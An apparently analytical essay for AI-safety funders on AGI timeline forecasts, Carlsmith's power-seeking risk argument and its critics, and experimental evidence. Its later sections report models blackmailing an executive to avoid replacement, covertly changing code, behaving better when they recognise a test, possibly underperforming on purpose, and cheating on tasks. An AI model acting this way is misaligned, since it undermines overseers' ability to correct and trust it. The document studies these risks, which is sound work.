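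In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought these dates forward, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, because AI developers working ten times as fast would need one year for what had looked like ten years' work. One commenter replied that experiments also need computing power, so automating the human work might not speed up research nearly as much.

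Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used it to limit the range of reasonable dates. That is also the safest use for a funder, although the range turned out to be too late.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

A funder also needs to know how much warning there will be. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson used a measure called effective compute:

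effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The length of the transition is roughly the increase in effective compute it requires divided by the yearly increase, with both measured in orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or four orders of magnitude. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take eight years. A more detailed model with extra bottlenecks lengthened this to 12 years. When Davidson let partly automated research speed up further research, the figure fell to five years. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges and got a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a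 10% chance of more than 12 years.

The distance is the weakest assumption. Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and evidence from biology and machine learning does little to narrow that range. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use, and it cannot be used to predict when a system will become skilled at deception. But if the three-year estimate is even roughly right, a funder that waits for large economic effects before training researchers will have few of them ready in time.

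### How the forecasts have fared

Davidson's 2023 model moved the median year for AGI from Cotra's 2053 to 2043, and even that now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, assumed slower progress than it reported, and said she had spent the least time on this part.

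In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got AGI in about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The result calls for some caution because the rest of the shift depended on Crox's estimate that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to ground in data.

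The strange anchors drew much of the criticism, but they affected the forecast far less than the assumed rate of algorithmic progress did. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, including algorithmic progress. Cotra had entered that rate as a single number, so the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates that are now typical forecasts. A funder reading such a forecast should first look for inputs entered without a range.

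Measurements of existing AI systems now provide a better check. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, times human experts on software tasks and finds the task length, in human time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted that it would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

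The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Task length may also become a less meaningful measure as tasks get longer, because people can split a month-long software project into shorter pieces. An AI system that handles 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects the same way. These results are strong evidence of fast progress in software, but weaker evidence about jobs where success is harder to check.

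Forecasters have also predicted AGI too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows forecasters moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A three-year grant is therefore a poor choice if it makes sense only under the current median forecast.

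### What current forecasts mean by AGI

Dates for AGI published in 2026 range from "already here" to mid-century, partly because forecasters are describing different systems. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia believes AGI has been achieved, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) explains that he meant an AI agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

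Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI on a scale. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that he raised this to 65% in November, amid a run of AI results in mathematics and physics that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

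Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a more demanding definition. In January he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, enough to invent something like general relativity, and physical skill. He put it five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October he had shortened this to two or three years, and that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously.

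The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The earlier dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which covers only software engineering.

| Forecaster | What must exist | Forecast |
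|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI that a leading AI company would keep for coding even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (one member's median) |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
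| Experts, June 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

The dates in the last two rows are conditional on the milestone being reached this century. Superforecasters gave that an 80% chance, so their date of 2047 corresponds to only about a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by that year.

Legg's forecast and the panel's are 20 years apart partly because they define their milestones differently. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and full AGI is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone, so on his view definitions account for at most six of the 20 years. The panel expects a much longer wait between milestones. Its median superforecaster expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, some 19 years before it outperforms top professionals everywhere.

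Both groups expect AI to be very good at software soon, but they disagree about how quickly other capabilities will follow. Davidson's 2023 model addressed this question, which remains open. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, found disagreement about how much automated AI research would speed up progress. Timing may also explain some of the gap between the two groups, since the panel answered months before the scientific results that changed Legg's view.

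People who use the same definition can still disagree. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adopts the definition Hassabis gave in January and says that nobody will meet it this decade. Marcus has long argued that the gains from larger models are fading, which is hard to reconcile with the measured progress since 2020. His doubts about AI's capacity for invention and physical skill are more reasonable, because software tests do not measure either.

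The relevant milestone for a funder is the capability that the feared harm requires, so the funder does not have to decide which of these systems counts as AGI. Helping a terrorist design a virus may require far less than full AGI, while overpowering every government may require more.

### Planning for capabilities whose route is foreseeable

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind plans without a firm date. They identify an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They respond by working on risks for which they can foresee how the capability might arise, and leaving more speculative ones to later research.

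The plan covers AI built with current training methods, up to systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sets aside new risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The researchers consider powerful AI plausible by 2030, so they favour safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods.

The rule depends on the assumption that AI capabilities improve continuously. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, general capabilities should not make large sudden jumps, so each generation of models gives some warning about the next. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because automated research could produce several generations in a short period.

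A foundation that adopts this rule can defend its grants to people who reject talk of superintelligence, and can test the funded work on existing models. But the rule suits developers better. DeepMind can revise its plans with every new model, whereas a foundation may need years to build up a research group. If progress accelerates, the deferred risks could become urgent before anyone has trained people to work on them. And if every developer defers the same risks, those risks are the most likely to need donor funding. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule to most of the budget and reserve a smaller part for long-term work on the deferred risks.

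### One grant, three arrival dates

Estimates of existential risk can depend on when superintelligent AI is assumed to arrive. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. He called both figures very uncertain.

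Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on either of two grants, each of which adds 0.1% to the field's output while its researchers are working. A year of fully useful work then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 10 chances in a million. The experiments grant pays for two years of tests on current models. The training grant pays for four years of doctoral study, after which the graduates do ten years of research. "Useful" is the share of the work, invented for this example, that still applies to the AI that arrives and that others would not have done by then.

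| Arrival | Experiments: risk removed | Training: risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 2 years × 80% useful = 16 in a million | 0 |
| In 10 years | 2 years × 20% useful = 4 in a million | 6 years × 50% useful = 30 in a million |
| In 30 years | 2 years × 2% useful = 0.4 in a million | 10 years × 10% useful = 10 in a million |

A funder who gives these dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% values the experiments at about 11 in a million and the training at 10. With probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, the experiments are worth 3.4 in a million and the training 17, five times as much.

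For the first funder, the training grant is worth nearly as much as the experiments, but it would appear worthless if the funder used only the median date, which is three years away. Training would be the better grant if a shorter course let graduates start work after two years. McAleese's figures make both grants look large, but the size of his yearly reduction does not affect how they compare, because it multiplies both columns equally.

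### Signs of a hidden capability assumption

Some proposals assume a capability without arguing for it. The signs are fairly easy to spot:

- The proposal refers to "AGI" or "advanced AI" but names no task that the system must be able to do.
- It takes the date from one milestone and the danger from another, for example by using a forecast for automated coding as the date when AI could overpower governments.
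- It treats a median as a deadline and gives no probability that the capability comes decades later or never.
- It quotes the panel's 2047 or 2050 without the condition that the milestone is reached this century.
- It calls the grant urgent because AI is close, then counts benefits that would take 20 years to appear.
- It assumes that automated research will speed up progress tenfold and does not consider limits on computing power or experiments.
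- It names no result that would move the date later.

Arguments against funding can also rest on an unstated assumption. A critic who says the money is wasted because today's AI cannot do something is forecasting that AI will still be unable to do it when the grant produces results, and should give a probability for that too.

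## Testing a conceptual argument for catastrophe

A funder who expects powerful AI still needs a reason to think it would do great harm. The main reason offered is a conceptual argument that a capable AI agent with a goal its developers did not intend would seek power over people, because power would help it reach that goal.

### Why capable agents might seek power

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake). The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world, including people, into them.

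The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* and think it uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which they take to include skill at ethical reasoning. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for a narrower skill, finding means to a given end. In their view, a system with general intelligence would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

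Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a paperclip-maximising AI could think about ethics perfectly well and still have no reason to change its goal. It would judge any new goal by its present one, and switching to preserving ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. Even if there are none, the orthogonality thesis establishes only that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

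Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals call for the same means, most of which are forms of power. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal intact, becomes more capable, and acquires money, computing power and technology. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to driving, where people have different destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel.

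In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2021) explains why power matters so much to the argument. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it is meant to serve. This behaviour is misaligned and harmful, but it does not threaten humanity. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its plans, or resisted the engineers who tried to disconnect it.

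One objection is that intelligent people often show little interest in power. Carlsmith answers that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He concedes that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, even when such plans would work. But he suspects this would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking something it could understand.

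### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned these ideas into six premises about the period to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Possibility, 65%: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
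2. Incentives, 80%: there are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failure, 65%: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment, 40%: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
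6. Catastrophe, 95%: this loss drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

The two premises at 40%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower the result the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith worried that developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their goals. For example, if a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. But he thought it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he expected tests to expose many problems before deployment. On disempowerment, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered such losses might still contain the systems responsible.

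In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report gives no new figures for the individual premises. Progress since 2021 has clearly strengthened the first two, but setting both at 100% raises the product of all six only to 9.9%. To get above 10%, one must also assign a higher probability to a later premise or add some probability for disasters that the six premises do not cover.

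He asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### What multiplication does to the answer

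Small differences of opinion about each premise become large differences in the product:

| Probability given to every premise | Product of six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Someone who thinks each premise is fairly likely, at 80%, gets a risk 17 times as high as someone who gives each a 50% chance. A funder could move from one row to another by rating each premise a little more likely, without having learned anything new.

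Yudkowsky argues that splitting a claim into many steps drives down its estimated probability, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put any premise above about 90%, so each extra premise lowers the result. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, governments and companies have ignored or mishandled the earlier warnings, so they are less likely than today's institutions to stop what comes next. An estimate of disempowerment based on today's institutions will therefore be too low.

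Carlsmith tested his estimate by compressing the argument into three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

The other objection is that a product of probabilities covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that did not look attractive to deploy. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The risk of deliberate misuse by people is separate and would add to the total.

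Soares, who reviewed the report, thought Carlsmith should have asked how many things must go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying the probabilities then lowers the estimated chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe. If survival requires four things, each 80% likely given the others, its probability is 41% and the risk is 59%. Neither framing is correct in itself, so a funder should try both and, if the answers are very different, find out which conditions appear in only one.

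The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within a decade, that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it, and that this is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions. The argument doesn't require multiplying many probabilities together. It is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it is much less useful for comparing grants, because the 1% is the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, not that it kills anyone. One commenter also objected that, even if the 1% is right, AI safety research would be neither neglected nor tractable.

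### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them agreed to have their estimates published, two anonymously. The estimates ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, but the mean was about 17% because Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave far higher figures than most of the others. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, whose combined estimate was 1%.

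The estimates for individual premises are more informative than the totals. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of Kokotajlo, the superforecasters and the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
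| High-impact failure | 65% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about whether the technology will be possible. They differ by a factor of 750 on alignment difficulty and 190 on disempowerment, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would do little to narrow their disagreement. The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that society could limit the damage. Their 40% for catastrophe also reflects a value judgment about how bad a future controlled by AI would be.

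The reviews give some support to both complaints about multiplying probabilities. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for the six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

### Thorstad's objections

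Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal realisation: some means, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

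Many proponents of the argument defend goal realisation and assume the rest. But agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one must show both that AI systems would want power and that they would care too little about its effects on people to hold back.

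Defenders usually answer that misaligned systems will lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad finds the usual examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals unconvincing. One program, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Both were very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly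 as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a danger Stuart Russell had described. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would misread its instructions like a badly written computer program. It is weak evidence about the system's goals, because a system that had only learned which answers people approve of would give the same reply as GPT-4o. Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system would understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue this for its own sake. Tests of what agents do when they can act are more relevant to that problem.

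### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that earn rewards for reaching certain states. In a simple case, an agent can shut down, or stay on and move to any one of nine other final states. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, one-tenth give shutdown the highest reward. In the other nine-tenths, the agent does best by staying on.

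The theorem generalises this. If one choice opens up every option that another does, perhaps under different labels, plus some more, then it is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other choice. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that the theorem concerns shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without trying to rule the world. In the theorem, power means being in a good position to achieve one's own goals, which might be harmless ones such as saving whales.

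He also doubts that the threat would last. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

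Thorstad's last objection is his strongest. We learn nothing about an agent's actual rewards by rearranging them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he nearly became one. Neither his upbringing nor the training of an AI system picks values at random from all the possible ones.

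In an earlier and longer working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also criticised a theorem by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Other philosophers have found further gaps in the argument. J. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer other agents to deal with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

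### How much of the argument survives

Tarsney, who reviewed the report and put the risk at 3.5%, gives the most careful reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to possible outcomes. He then asks what we should expect an agent to choose if we know only that it has goals.

Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the extra power would help whatever the agent's goal, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and would accept some loss or risk to reach it. Survival is usually a position of this kind, because a surviving agent can either act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can only do nothing.

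Most real choices are less clear, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. With four possible outcomes, imagine a choice between two kinds of power:

- Veto: rule out one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others.
- Boost: raise one outcome to a one-half chance, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

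An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the veto, because the veto guarantees it a good result and the boost gives it only a five-sixths chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome, compared with one-third under the veto. An observer could not tell which agent was seeking more power without knowing what each agent wanted.

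The uncertainty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever its goal. It would also have no reason to prefer Dreamland, since it could have those states and everything else. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where no agent can expect such control. The premises about high-impact failure and disempowerment are therefore linked, because systems have most reason to seek power in the situations where they are likely to succeed. A reviewer who treats the two as independent will probably underestimate the risk.

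Tarsney defends only part of the argument. He does not argue for the orthogonality thesis or the claim that alignment is hard, and he does not assume that real AI systems will have random goals. Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from others, although it often will when agents want incompatible things.

Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems cannot support a forecast of catastrophe without further evidence about how training shapes goals. But he asks defenders to prove more than Carlsmith's argument requires. The claim of catastrophic goal pursuit covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failure requires only that some deployed systems seek power. If only a few did, well-behaved systems might help contain them, which would justify a lower estimate of disempowerment but not one near zero. An argument can also be incomplete without its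 conclusion being very unlikely. To justify a figure as low as 0.1% for alignment difficulty, Thorstad needs positive evidence that training reliably produces safe goals, and his paper offers only a little.

Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. That is true, but how much more attractive depends on how far the estimated risk falls and on what a grant can achieve.

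### Questions for a grant officer

A grant officer can start by asking which premise most affects the risk estimate, for example by treating each premise as certain in turn and seeing how much the estimate changes. In Carlsmith's argument, certainty about either alignment difficulty or disempowerment would raise the risk from 5.1% to 12.8%, while certainty about catastrophe would raise it only to 5.4%. The officer should then check that the grant addresses a premise with a large effect. Research on training methods could make alignment easier, and plans for containing rogue systems could make disempowerment less likely. A grant that only refines the forecast of when AI will arrive does not help resolve the main disagreement.

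The applicant should also be able to say what evidence would count against the premise. Suppose AI agents are given tests that tempt them to seek power. An advocate might expect agents to pass 50% of the time if alignment is hard, because some would hide their aims, and 90% of the time if it is easy. A pass would then lower Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to 27%, and the overall risk to 3.5%. A failure would raise the 40% to 77%. If the advocate thinks a pass is equally likely either way, the tests cannot count against the premise, and the officer should ask what could. Sceptics should also be able to say what would change their minds. On the same assumptions, a failure would raise Thorstad's 0.1% only to 0.5%, so anyone who starts that low has almost decided the matter before seeing the results. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a list of claims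 close to Carlsmith's premises, which makes it easier to match findings to the relevant steps of the argument.

Another test is whether the same form of argument has failed before. The step from "there are strong incentives to build it" to "people will build it" has a mixed record. Carlsmith writes that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they did, and that societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Sceptics have made similar mistakes, as Karnofsky did with his tool argument.

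Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed the report, observed in an online post that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. This could happen even if all the risks were small. Researchers might reasonably put a new, poorly understood risk at 10% at first, and in most cases closer study would lower that estimate. Risks that are hard to study would stay at 10%, so a high estimate may partly reflect how little anyone has been able to find out.

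The failure of past predictions of human extinction is weaker evidence against a new one than it seems, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction. It is fairer to test the intermediate steps of the argument. Forecasts of rapid AI progress have held up well so far, but predictions about disempowerment have no comparable record, and researchers have been able to test the difficulty of alignment only on systems much weaker than those in the argument.

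## Weighing experiments on AI models and real incidents

Researchers can test the power-seeking argument only on current models, some of which did serious, unplanned damage in 2026. These tests and incidents are mainly evidence about Carlsmith's premise that alignment is difficult. They are much weaker evidence about disempowerment, because no current system has come close to disempowering humanity.

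Findings about what causes a behaviour usually carry over to future systems better than findings about how often it occurs. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are hostile after a certain kind of training. That figure depends on the model, the questions and the grading, so it might be 5% or 80% for the next model. But if the experiment shows that the training caused the hostility, the result matters as long as developers train models in a similar way.

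Good behaviour is harder to extrapolate, because a model too weak to seize power has had no real chance to try. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared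 when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a larger effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. The researchers then adjusted the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, in a direction associated with honesty. This raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, but 21% to 24% of the answers were still misaligned.

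Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example. The damage also varied between questions. The model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned each answer would be afterwards, so developers may be able to find some weak points in advance.

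These experiments are strong evidence that training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the examples used, which supports Carlsmith's worry that developers do not directly control a system's goals. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data and giving an offensive answer is very different from planning to gain power. The same tendency might help developers if the effects of training on good behaviour spread as widely.

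### Simulated dilemmas

Other experiments give a model a fictional task and a reason to misbehave. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the agent and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a 2026 update, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four more failures in simulations, including agents that covertly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud.

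The researchers designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 96% rate is almost no guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested (6.5%).

Good test results are less reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The models might also do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities.

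*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. As the tasks got harder, the errors became more scattered, as if the models were failing at random rather than consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The researchers concluded that future AI failures would look more like industrial accidents. Kinne objects that they measured errors against the known answers to benchmark questions, which cannot show how a model behaves in open-ended work. This is a good objection because a model has little to gain from a hidden goal when it answers an exam question. Still, the study gives funders some reason to support accident prevention as well as research on misaligned goals.

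### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming, in which AI models covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funds research on AI risk. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In the best-known case, a chimpanzee called Nim appeared to sign sentences, but his trainers found from recordings that he was often copying signs they had just made.

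Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. The blackmail study is vulnerable to all three criticisms. Its story makes it easy to see fear and cunning in the agent, and a model trained on human fiction might just be continuing a familiar plot. The emergent misalignment work is less vulnerable because it compares rates before and after training and includes a control that could have disproved its explanation.

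One reply is that a system can do harm without human motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI catastrophe, rejects the idea that AI agents act of their own volition but accepts that software can do terrible damage without it. This only partly answers the complaint about human traits, because a forecast of catastrophe depends heavily on whether a model is acting out a story or pursuing a goal. The first will probably stop when the story changes, while the second may look for another way to reach its goal.

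Another reply is to collect cases that nobody staged. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes more than 100 solutions in which models cheated at their tasks, and 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. But many of the public accounts are still anecdotal, with too little detail to interpret confidently.

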